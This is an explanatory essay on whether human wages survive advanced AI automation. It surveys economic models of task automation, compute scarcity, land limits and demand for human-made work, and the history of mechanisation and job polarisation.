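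The wage then falls by 85% while machines take over only nine more tasks in every hundred. When 90% of tasks are automated, there are ten workers for each remaining task and about eleven machines for each automated one, so human work is hardly scarcer than machine work. At 10/11 they are equally scarce, and the wage is 1 from then on, however many more tasks machines learn to do. Wages therefore collapse while there are still about nine tasks in every hundred that only people can do. Someone watching wages would have had no warning, since wages were close to their peak when 80% of tasks were automated.

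A final wage of 1 would match what workers earned before any automation, but it could still be lower than today's wage. Korinek and Suh start their simulations from something more like today's economy, in which machines already do 61% of tasks and workers get about two-thirds of income. The wage is about 1.4 at their starting values and ends at 0.5. The economist Robin Hanson found a similar pattern in an earlier model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Wages rise while computers do the few jobs that suit them best, and can fall once computers do most jobs.

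More machines postpone the collapse. With 10,000 machines instead of 1,000, labour stays scarce until machines can do 99% of the tasks. So wages depend on how quickly automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, compared with how quickly saving funds more machines to work alongside them. But once machines can do everything, extra machines no longer help workers, because no remaining task requires people.

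### Thick and thin tails

If task complexity has a maximum, the automation index eventually passes it and the wage falls to what a machine earns. Korinek and Suh also consider the case with no maximum. They assume that the share of tasks above any level of complexity i shrinks in proportion to i^(−λ), a pattern called a Pareto tail. A small λ makes the tail thick, meaning that many tasks are very complex. When λ = 1, each doubling of the automation index removes half of the tasks that people still have. When λ = 0.1, it removes only 7%.

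Wages can collapse even if there are always tasks that only people can do, because the tail of harder tasks may be too thin. In the economy that Korinek and Suh simulate, wages rise forever only if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year, and they rise fastest when it shrinks by 9% a year. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, workers crowd into the remaining tasks faster than savers can pay for new machines, and wages collapse.

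These percentages come from an imagined economy in which capital can grow by 18% a year, so they are not forecasts. They show how thick the tail would have to be for wages to keep rising if machines improved quickly. Korinek estimates that the effective computing power used to train leading AI systems has grown about tenfold a year, fourfold from more computing and 2.5-fold from better algorithms. If the automation index grew that fast in this economy, wages would keep rising only if each tenfold increase automated less than about a sixth of the tasks people still had.

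Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | What they assume about tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No maximum complexity; the share left to people shrinks by 1% a year | They grow by about 2% a year, as output does |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise a little, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
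| Bout of automation | Machines quickly learn to do many tasks, but an endless tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 20-year and 5-year figures come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who in 2023 expected AGI in "5 to 20 years". In both AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat.

The last scenario should worry defenders of moving up, because they could be right about the long run and still see wages collapse. Even if machines never reach some work, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons, wages stay low until people have saved and invested enough in machines to make labor scarce again. That takes most of a decade in the simulation, and could take longer in an economy that saves less.

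Korinek and Suh then consider production that also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. Labour eventually loses its scarcity even in the business-as-usual scenario, because the shortage limits how much capital is worth building. In their simulation, wages peak after about 10 years. Automating research has the opposite effect. Technology improves so fast that wages take off even after they have fallen to what machines earn. The two changes probably belong in the same model, which they leave to future work.

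They also let workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Once the index passes a worker's limit, she earns only what a machine would bring in, while workers above it may do better than ever. Only people who can do the harder tasks can move up, and there are fewer of them each year. A government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible could hold automation back. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would start doing so in year 14 and eventually give up almost all the output the economy could have produced.

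### Are there really no new tasks?

The argument that new tasks recombine old ones overlooks the skill needed to combine them. Every English novel uses the same 26 letters, but being able to print letters doesn't enable a machine to write novels. Combining old tasks well takes planning and judgement, which may be the hard part of a new occupation. Korinek and Suh can answer that brains also plan with finite computation, so planning belongs on the list of elementary tasks. That saves the argument, but it makes the list so broad that it includes anything a person can do. The claim that new tasks only recombine old ones then adds little to the claim that brains do finite computation.

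New occupations could also help workers for a long time without requiring new skills. Repairing robots takes looking, reaching, gripping and working out what went wrong, which people have always done. Some of these skills are among those Moravec considered hardest for machines, so every new repair shop adds to demand for work that is hard to automate. Korinek and Suh keep the distribution of tasks fixed. If new products kept using more of whatever machines could not yet do, the share of such tasks would grow as automation advanced. Wages would then collapse later, but because the human brain is finite, machines would still eventually be able to do every task people can.

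Some work may also depend on who does it rather than on how much computation it takes, as with a judge's authority. Korinek and Suh accept that societies might reserve such jobs for people.

### Can machines reach the limit?

A limit can exist without engineers being able to reach it. John McCarthy, then Moravec's adviser, wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He thought researchers lacked ideas rather than hardware, and that the computers of the day could achieve human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough.

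The theorem that neural networks can approximate any function does not resolve McCarthy's doubt. It guarantees that a suitable network exists, but does not show how to find it or how much data that would take. Carlsmith gives a similar warning about his estimates, which assume the right software and do not account for how hard it would be to create. Erdil pointed out the same gap in December 2024. Leading AI systems already used more computing and far more data than a brain does, yet people remained better at many things, so he concluded that the brain must have better algorithms for them.

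Moravec's best reply is that evolution produced intelligence without any ideas. Answering his commentators in 1998, he estimated that natural intelligence took at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including the failures, and noted that engineers had already covered much of the same ground. Moravec (1998), *Power and Presence*, estimated that computers were gaining capacity about ten million times faster than nervous systems had during evolution. The comparison with evolution is a good reason to think that human-level machines are possible, but a much weaker guide to when they will arrive, since evolution may have succeeded by luck and engineers cannot run 10¹⁸ lifetimes.

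Machines could be capable of every task and still be too few to do them all. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that, if total computing power stops growing, people keep some part in any essential physical task where replacing them would take more computing power than exists. This would happen at Moravec's peaks, because they need the most computing power. The lower the limit on computing power, the more likely this is. If one H100 chip matches one brain, replacing a billion workers would take about a billion H100 chips. Industry could build that many over time unless energy shortages, material shortages or governments prevented it.

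For people choosing careers now, how quickly machines master harder tasks matters more than whether task difficulty has an upper limit. A limit that machines would take two centuries to reach would make little difference to anyone working today.

### What sets the pace

Korinek and Suh assume a speed for the automation index without explaining it. Moravec thought that computing power set the speed, calling it "the pacing factor for AI". If hardware was what mattered, Hanson asked him in 1998, why not dismiss most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest? He also pointed out that Moravec's evidence came from chess, speech and image recognition, where researchers already knew that computing power was the constraint. Many other researchers thought their fields were limited by the amount of knowledge in their programs.

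Moravec replied with a rough calculation in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. If a funder keeps only ten of them and spends the savings on supercomputers, they have enough computing power by year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. So even by his account, progress depends on people's experiments as well as on hardware.

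Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model a different constraint, the data that machines learn from. Much of that data, such as recordings of customer calls or a law firm's past cases, comes from people doing their jobs. These records can later train machines to do the same tasks, so in this model labour "trains its own replacement". More data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and helps them take over others.

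Whether machines reach every task then depends partly on whether one task can stand in for another. When tasks are poor substitutes, the economy has to keep doing the ones for which machines have little data, and doing them generates that data. Machines eventually take over every task, and wages rise for a while and then stagnate. When tasks are good substitutes and extra data soon stops helping much, production can shift towards the tasks that machines already do well. The other tasks never generate enough data for machines to take them over, so people keep them and wages go on growing. Work that the economy cannot do without is therefore not the safest for workers, contrary to the usual intuition, because it keeps generating the data that machines need.

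People lose that escape if data from one task helps machines with others. For example, records of warehouse picking might help a robot stack shelves, and records of shelf-stacking might help it tidy a kitchen. Farboodi and colleagues show that if chains like this connect all the tasks, machines take over all of them in the long run, however substitutable the tasks are. Before then, a few data-rich industries may automate quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere.

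People lose tasks to machines slowly, at least when the amount of capital is fixed. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, the share of tasks left to people falls exponentially, so each halving takes as long as the one before. In the data model it falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last, for example 10 years, then 20, then 40. People keep doing the remaining tasks even though machines could do them, because machines are inefficient at those tasks and computing power is worth more elsewhere. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy accumulate capital, output grows explosively, but wages still stagnate in the long run.

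## The case that people keep paid work even then

Firms may leave a task to people even when a machine could do it, because they can earn more by using the machine elsewhere. Some economists accept that machines may one day be able to do everything but still expect people to earn money. They think either that computing capacity will stay scarce or that buyers will want a person to provide some things.

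### Scarce compute

Restrepo (2025), Acemoglu's co-author on the race model, gives the fullest model of the scarcity argument in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that engineers develop AGI, so that a finite amount of compute (computing capacity) can replace an hour of any kind of human work. The amount may be small for bookkeeping and enormous for plumbing, and for physical work it includes the energy that robots use. He also assumes that the world's compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

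Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can keep growing only if the amount of bottleneck work keeps increasing. If it stood still, the price of that work would rise without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, advancing science and defending countries. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics. These are guesses, because the classification depends on what people will want in an economy that nobody has seen. He proves that machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

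This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries. That principle suggests that people should specialise in some of the bottleneck work and leave the rest to machines. The firm with one clerk and one machine shows what goes wrong. In an hour, the machine can check 60 invoices or resolve six complaints, and the clerk can resolve two. If one complaint comes in for every 30 invoices, the machine checks 60 invoices an hour and the clerk resolves the two complaints that come with them.

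Now the firm grows and rents ten machines. If all ten checked invoices, they could check 600 an hour, but 20 complaints would come in each hour and the clerk could resolve only two. So the firm moves machines onto complaints until complaints are resolved as fast as they come in, at 465 invoices and 15.5 complaints an hour. The clerk still works only on complaints, where the clerk's comparative advantage lies, but machines now resolve 13.5 of the 15.5.

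In Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price at which they trade. People are like the small country, and machines are like the large one. Before the firm grew, it could not expand without more of the clerk's time, so she could ask for a good part of what it earned. After it grew, an hour of her work was worth the twenty minutes of machine time it saved.

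### What sets the wage

Restrepo turns this into a formula. If all work is bottleneck work and machines can do it all, the economy produces

output = A × (Q + C₁H₁ + C₂H₂ + …)

Here Q is the machines' compute, A is the output that one more unit of compute adds, H₁ is the number of workers with the first skill, and C₁ is the compute it would take to replace one of them at the most demanding task she can do. She earns A × C₁. Before AGI, more machines made workers more productive, but this formula adds human and machine work together, so another data centre doesn't change anyone's wage.

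Suppose an economy has equal numbers of bookkeepers and plumbers and spends half its income on each kind of work. Before AGI, both earn $30 an hour. Replacing an hour of bookkeeping takes one unit of compute, and replacing an hour of plumbing takes nine. The economy can replace some plumbing with more bookkeeping, so machines can match the $60 of output that one bookkeeper and one plumber produced in an hour with the least compute by doing three hours of bookkeeping and twenty minutes of plumbing. That takes six units of compute, so each unit is worth $10. The bookkeeper's wage falls to $10 an hour and the plumber's rises to $90, which raises their combined earnings from $60 an hour to $100.

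If software became more efficient at both tasks equally, neither wage would change. If both tasks needed a tenth of the compute, each unit of compute would produce ten times as much and be worth $100, so the wages would still be $10 and $90. The bookkeeper's wage falls when software improves faster at bookkeeping than at plumbing. If bookkeeping needed a quarter of the compute and plumbing needed as much as before, her wage would halve to $5 and the plumber's would double to $180.

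So how unevenly AI prices fall, and whether compute keeps its value, matter more to workers than how fast those prices fall. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell in 2026, said that an H100 chip cost more to rent than three years earlier, even though the world had better chips and far more of them, because smarter models had made compute more useful. That fits Restrepo's assumption, but the record is short compared with the decades in which, as Trammell put it, the value of computation halved every 18 months.

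Work that only people do pays no better in this model. If a potter earned more than it would cost to replace her with compute, somebody would replace her. Restrepo argues that potters keep their jobs because so many people already make pots that the work pays too little to be worth automating.

Wages can still grow if AI also does research. In a second version of the model, better technology makes both compute and workers more productive. Suppose compute grows by 20% a year and, as new ideas get harder to find, technology improves half as fast. Then wages grow by 10% a year and output by 30%, so workers get richer but their share of output shrinks.

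### A share that tends to zero

In both versions the labour share heads towards zero, because compute keeps growing while the population doesn't. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, the labour share can't exceed people's share of total compute, human and machine combined. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹⁶ each, ten billion people perform 10²⁶ operations a second, and the ceiling depends on how much compute the machines have.

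| Machine compute (operations a second) | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|
| 10²² | 99.99% |
| 10²⁵ | 91% |
| 10²⁶ | 50% |
| 10²⁷ | 9% |
| 10²⁸ | 1% |

The first row roughly matches the world in 2025, according to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. Machine compute would have to grow ten-thousandfold to bring the ceiling on the labour share down to one half, which would take about 13 years if it doubled every year and 27 if it doubled every two. At 10¹⁸ operations per person, it would have to grow a millionfold. The labour share itself could fall much sooner for other reasons or stay well below the ceiling, so these figures are not forecasts of it.

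In *Discussion*, a 2025 reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. The performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors rose by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

AI capacity looks much closer to the size of the human workforce when measured in agents instead of operations. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once. Running day and night, those copies would work as many hours as 145 million to 750 million people working 2,000 hours a year, compared with a world workforce of more than three billion. An agent isn't equivalent to a worker, and it can't do physical work. But if it can do a useful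 part of an office job with far less than 10¹⁶ operations a second, then that figure overstates the computing needed for office work.

### The no-AI zone

Workers can get richer while their share of income shrinks, and Restrepo has a short proof that as a group they don't get poorer. If a thousand people with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce moved to an island after AGI and worked as everyone did before AI, each would produce, on average, what a worker used to earn. He assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that a small copy of an economy produces as much per person as the original.

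The mainland loses whatever the islanders were adding to its output, which in a competitive market equals their wages. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move can't raise total output, and the island can produce no more than the mainland loses. The old wages therefore add up to no more than the new ones.

The proof compares the world after AGI with a world that has no compute, rather than with today's economy. Thompson and colleagues object that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Korinek and Suh's model supports this objection, because its wage rises far above the starting level and then falls back to it. Restrepo's result holds in that model, since the final wage is no lower than the first, but it doesn't rule out a fall from the peak. In the simulations that start from an economy similar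 to today's, workers lose almost two-thirds of their wage.

Today's workers could set up an island of their own only if they owned the machines. Korinek and Suh give an illustration with ten machines for every worker. When machines do 80% of tasks, output per worker is 7.3 and the wage is 6.6. Renting all ten machines costs only 0.7, because machines are plentiful and useless without people to do the other tasks. After full automation, each machine can earn 1 on the mainland, so the islanders would have to pay 10 in rent to produce 7.3. A worker who owned ten machines would have an income of 11 on the mainland and no reason to leave.

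How suddenly wages change depends on whether compute or software limits automation. Restrepo finds that if engineers know how to automate work but lack the compute, machines take over gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute, and total wages rise as they do. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, a breakthrough can automate a whole task at once. When a group of workers loses its last task this way, its pay drops abruptly to the cost of the compute that could replace those workers. Workers whose tasks are automated later can earn large premiums in the meantime.

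People may also stay competitive with AI for longer in teams than alone. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, imagine coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. Each person's weaker skill lowers their output, so an AI that scored 4 at both would outperform any of them working alone. But a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both and can beat a team of copies of the AI. This protection ends if the AI surpasses the best specialists, or if its copies learn to work together much better than people do. Firms can also copy a skilled AI for the price of compute, so the extra pay that rare human skills now earn would disappear.

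All of this assumes that employers pay people what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to change that.

### Land, energy and subsistence

People in the zone would also need somewhere to live. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if production needs something that nobody can make more of, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". People who own no land, however, might not share in that gain.

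Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, takes the worry much further. He treats AGIs as extra workers in a standard formula for output:

output = T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

T stands for technology, L for labour (people and AGIs together), K for capital and W for land. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by n⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, meaning landowners receive a tenth of income, a tenfold expansion cuts wages by 21% and a millionfold expansion cuts them by 75%. Technology would have to improve fourfold to offset the millionfold expansion, which does not seem hard for an economy with that many AGIs.

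Barnett agrees that technology could keep wages up for many years. He is pessimistic about what happens when technology reaches physical limits. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, when technology improved slowly, growing populations pushed wages down to subsistence. Wages fell no further because people died below that level, which made labour scarcer. AGIs that can replace people remove this floor, because they can keep working at a wage that covers only their energy.

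Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this outcome, just as it didn't protect the clerk's wage when machine time got cheap. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He bases those odds on his own judgement of how soon technology will slow down and how much land and energy will matter by then, not on the model. Anyone who expects centuries of fast progress should put them much lower.

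People can be well off without high wages, and Barnett doesn't predict mass starvation. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that most people will end up much better off, with income from investments and other sources replacing wages. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this view. The replacement income would help only people who have investments or a government willing to support them. The three also give up the claim that people will live from paid work.

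### Wanting a person

Restrepo's cap on wages assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He describes an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and he doubts that patients would insist on a human. Thompson and colleagues reply that spectators pay to watch human athletes struggle and succeed, so a faster robot is no substitute. People also still follow human chess tournaments, even though computers have been better than any human player for many years.

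Where buyers will accept only a person, no amount of compute can replace the worker, so the cap does not apply. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows how large the effect could be, with the example of essential physical work that machines can never do. If people always spend the same fraction of their income on that work, the labour share settles at that fraction, however much compute there is. Work that buyers want done by a person would have the same effect.

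Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people though machines could do it, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing. By their condition for scarcity, reserved work must make up more than one task in eleven if there are ten machines for every worker, but only about one in a thousand if there are a thousand for every worker. The required share is this low because in their model nothing a machine makes can take the place of a human priest or judge.

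They also suggest how such jobs could disappear. If AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones, leaving verdicts to people might become hard to defend. A robot priest might become impossible to tell from a human one, perhaps by making mistakes on purpose. Susskind expects machines to take over tasks relentlessly, but he thinks some work may remain because people prefer a human or believe a human ought to do it. He also acknowledges that preferences can weaken as machines improve. A patient who wants a human doctor today might reconsider if the machine were far less likely to miss a tumour. The belief that a human ought to judge other humans may last longer, at least among people who hold it regardless of the results.

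Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, bases his case on ability instead of taste. He argues that AI learns from records and that some skills leave none, such as a teacher's sense that a student has stopped listening. He expects tasks that need these skills to stay human however cheap compute becomes, and their pay to rise. He cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than unaided ones to get the right answer on a task that combined an executive interview with company data. That result comes from one task and a 2023 model. Cameras and microphones can also record much of what a teacher notices, so the missing data may become available.

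### What buyers pay

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas thinks rich economies will shift towards what he calls the relational sector, where the human is part of what the customer is buying. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality staff as well as artists. When machines made food cheap, people spent the savings on other things, and the share of Americans who work on farms fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2%. He expects the same to happen with everything AI makes cheap. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, but the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. However, the waiters and teachers were usually human, as in the wider shift to services, so we can't tell from these figures who would choose a cheaper service without a human.

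Starbucks is a better test, because machines that make coffee already exist. The company automated more of its coffee making, decided that this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay longer. But this is weak evidence that customers value contact with staff, because it comes from one company and better seats don't involve such contact.

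Experiments can separate the effect of who made a product from the effect of the product itself by changing only the label. Columbia Business School describes a study that used 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations. In a pretest, participants generally could not tell which was which, even when they felt sure, so any preference had to come from being told who made the picture. The experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found a preference for work labeled as human-made, and people rated a work lower even when AI had only assisted a human artist.

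Part of the appeal is owning something that others can't have. Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, would not be able to get it. In the art-print experiment that Albrecht cites, being the only copy added more than twice as much to the value of a human-made print as to an AI-made one. Imas told Patel that the price of the human-made print dropped a lot when buyers heard there were 500 copies. This makes it harder to employ millions of people this way, because an artist who makes enough prints to earn a living may lose much of the premium that a single print would earn.

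People may also say they value human work but not pay for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) ran an experiment with 654 participants and real incentives, comparing people's opinions of creative writing with what they would give up to read it. They write that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are". Heinrich (2026) registered a trial, *Valuing AI Art*, that uses auctions to measure what people will pay for art and for mugs with poems on them, depending on whether they know a person or an AI made the work. Including mugs is useful because most human work is closer to an everyday product than to fine art.

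None of these experiments is about care, which would have to provide most of the jobs. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data they need. For example, they would have to ask patients how much more they would pay for a doctor to deliver the diagnosis in person if AI did everything else.

### How many workers that could employ

Live performance employs few people. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of national income, or about 1% of all wages, according to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A singer can entertain a thousand people at once, so even a much richer audience would not need many more singers.

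One-to-one work could employ far more. Suppose everyone wanted an hour a day of another person's undivided attention, and each worker provided five hours a day, averaged over the year. One person in five would have to do this work, equal to more than two-fifths of the people who have jobs now. If workers served people in groups of ten, one person in fifty would be enough. So the number of jobs depends on whether people want individual or group attention, and on whether they will pay for individual attention.

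Trammell, who wrote the Forethought essay, shows that even a mild taste for human work could in principle keep the labour share high. He imagines buyers who can get up to ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods but at most one from human work. Their total satisfaction is 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work. If human work stays at one unit per person while machine-made goods multiply, a growing share of spending goes to human work.

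| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

As machine-made goods become more plentiful, buyers value each extra one less, and the price falls faster than the quantity rises. Human work keeps its price because it stays scarce.

After making this case, Trammell argues that things probably won't turn out this way. New machine-made goods keep arriving, as his Coca-Cola comparison suggests, so buyers need not tire of them. He asks Patel's listeners to imagine a Mongolian economist of the distant past, who might have reasoned that people would soon have enough yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches. Nobody in an arms race ever has enough weapons, because each side wants more than the other. And some people might spend without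 limit on living longer or on philanthropy.

His most original objection is about time. Watching a play takes an evening, and the better the alternatives, the more people give up by spending the evening there. Many people would already choose a driverless taxi over one with a driver, even if the one with a driver were free. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might likewise turn down human performances even when they are free. The objection is weaker for care, where customers may want to spend that time with another person.

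Patel raised a different problem. When people buy machine-made goods, the money goes to the owners of the machines, and it reaches workers only if those owners buy human work. Machines that build other machines don't buy any. If a few people own most of the machines, everyone else's wages depend on their spending, and each owner has only 24 hours a day in which to be served.

Imas thinks the labour share may well shrink, but demand for human involvement will keep it from falling to zero. He also says his argument fits rich countries best, because poorer ones have built their economies on producing the kinds of goods AI would make cheap.

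### What would tell the positions apart

Nobody has observed an economy in which machines can do everything, so evidence on whether people would keep paid work in one can only be indirect. Relevant evidence includes the price of compute, who owns the machines, and how much people spend on human services once a good machine alternative exists.

History is better evidence of whether people can keep moving up. If they can, most tasks that looked safe from machines should have stayed safe for at least the length of a working life. New kinds of work should have appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones, and many of the people who lost tasks should have moved into that work. If machines will eventually reach every task, they should be taking over tasks that need more and more computation, and new tasks should be staying with people for less and less time. It also matters whether workers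 who lose a task lose their jobs too, because a bookkeeper who stops adding up columns and starts advising clients has moved up without changing jobs.

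## Which tasks machines have taken and which they have left

The first tasks that machines took over on a large scale needed strength or steady repetition. According to the US Department of Agriculture's history of American farming, growing 100 bushels of wheat took 250 to 300 hours of labour in 1830, when farmers cut the crop with sickles and beat out the grain by hand. By 1890 it took 40 to 50 hours, because horses and machines such as binders and threshers had taken over much of the work.

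The economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that 36% of British workers were in farming, forestry and fishing in 1801, 22% in 1851 and 9% in 1901. Over the same century the share in industry and mining rose from 30% to 46%. Machines were only part of the reason farming's share fell, since Britain also came to import much of its food. But the share also fell in the United States, which exported food, though more slowly, from about three-quarters of workers in 1800 to 40% in 1900.

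Machines took over farm work one task at a time, even within a single crop. They had been separating cotton fibre from seed since the 1790s, but in 1950 people still picked more than 90% of American cotton by hand. By 1970 machines picked nearly all of it, though people still pick most strawberries by hand.

In textiles, machines took over spinning before weaving. Cheap yarn made hand weaving boom, and Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers by 1820. Power looms then reduced their number to about 40,000 by 1850. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, thinks the Luddites, the skilled textile workers who protested against the machines, had good reason to be afraid. Factories destroyed their trade, and by his account working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. The early factories also hired many children and unmarried women, so the new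 jobs often went to people other than the displaced workers.

### Work by the rulebook

Later factories and offices needed people who could read, count and follow instructions, such as machinists, typists, bookkeepers and telephone operators. Employers left many of them little room for judgement. In 1911 the management theorist Frederick Winslow Taylor described a system in which managers planned each man's work at least a day ahead and gave him written instructions. Autor argues that having so little discretion made these workers' tasks unusually easy to automate once machines could follow written instructions too.

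Computers took over sums like those done by the human computers in Langley's West Area, and then much other work. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) set out to explain which tasks computers take and which they leave. It sorted tasks into four kinds, according to whether they are routine or non-routine and whether they are cognitive or manual. Routine tasks follow rules that someone can write down, and cognitive tasks handle information.

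| Kind of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Bookkeeping, calculation | Replace people |
| Routine manual | Repetitive assembly, sorting | Replace people |
| Non-routine cognitive | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people | Make people more productive |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little either way |

A small model shows why cheap computers would help some workers and hurt others:

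output = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

In a model of production where computers can replace routine labour but make non-routine labour more productive, a firm will pay for an hour of routine work only what it would cost to have a computer do it. If non-routine work has a weight of one half in production, on a scale from 0 to 1, halving the price of computing halves the wage for routine work and doubles the wage for non-routine work. People who can do both then switch to non-routine work.

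To see whether this had happened, the three economists used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which Labor Department examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. They chose five of the scales to measure different kinds of task. For example, they used the math a job required to measure non-routine analytic work, and responsibility for directing and planning to measure non-routine interactive work, such as managing. They matched the ratings to census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998, and scaled each measure so that its 1960 average was 50.

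| Kind of task | Change in average score, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|
| Non-routine interactive | +11.5 |
| Non-routine analytic | +6.8 |
| Routine manual | −4.3 |
| Routine cognitive | −8.7 |

Both kinds of routine work grew in the 1960s and began to decline at about the time companies started buying computers in large numbers. Non-routine manual work shrank in every decade, fastest in the 1960s, and the model does not explain this decline.

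The matching dates are weak evidence that computers caused the shift, because much else changed in the 1970s. Autor and colleagues therefore compared industries and found that those that adopted computers faster also moved away from routine tasks faster in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. The same industries showed no such pattern in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that they were already moving that way for some other reason. The shift also appeared among workers with the same education, especially high school graduates and people with some college, so it didn't come only from firms hiring more college graduates.

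Some people changed tasks without changing jobs. The Labor Department's job guide described secretaries in 1976 as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers, and in 2000 as training new staff and doing research on the internet. The economists estimate that task changes explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and that almost half of that effect comes from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

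The measures are crude, though. The economists used finger dexterity to measure routine manual work, but dentists need it too. The *Dictionary* also had limited coverage of service jobs. When the economists tried broader combinations of scales, the link between computers and the fall in routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s. The overall pattern held, but the 60% figure is a rough estimate.

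### The shrinking middle

Many routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, paid middling wages. When computers took over their tasks, employment shrank in the middle of the pay scale and grew at both ends. Economists call this job polarisation.

*Explaining Job Polarization* (2014), by Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons, measured job polarization in 16 western European countries. It ranked occupations by pay and tracked each pay group's share of employment.

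| Occupations | Share of employment, 1993 | Change by 2010 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight highest-paid, such as managers and professionals | 32% | +5.6 |
| Nine in the middle, such as office clerks and machine operators | 47% | −9.3 |
| Four lowest-paid, such as care workers, shop assistants and cleaners | 22% | +3.7 |

They considered whether firms had simply moved the middle jobs abroad, and concluded that technology mattered much more.

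David Autor and David Dorn found in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013) that service jobs such as cleaning, food service, security and home care rose from about 13% of the hours worked by Americans with no college education in 1980 to about 20% in 2005. The share grew most in places that had relied most on routine jobs, and those places had also adopted computers fastest. Pay in service jobs grew faster than in other low-skilled work, but from a low base.

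For many people, moving to tasks that were harder for machines meant taking lower-paid work. Most able-bodied adults can clean or serve food with little training. Autor writes that people who would once have qualified for clerical or factory work had to take hands-on service jobs, which pushed down wages that were already low. He puts 60% of American adults without a bachelor's degree in low-paid service work. Many of them never held a middle-paid job. Employment shares don't distinguish typists who became home carers from school leavers who would have been typists in 1975.

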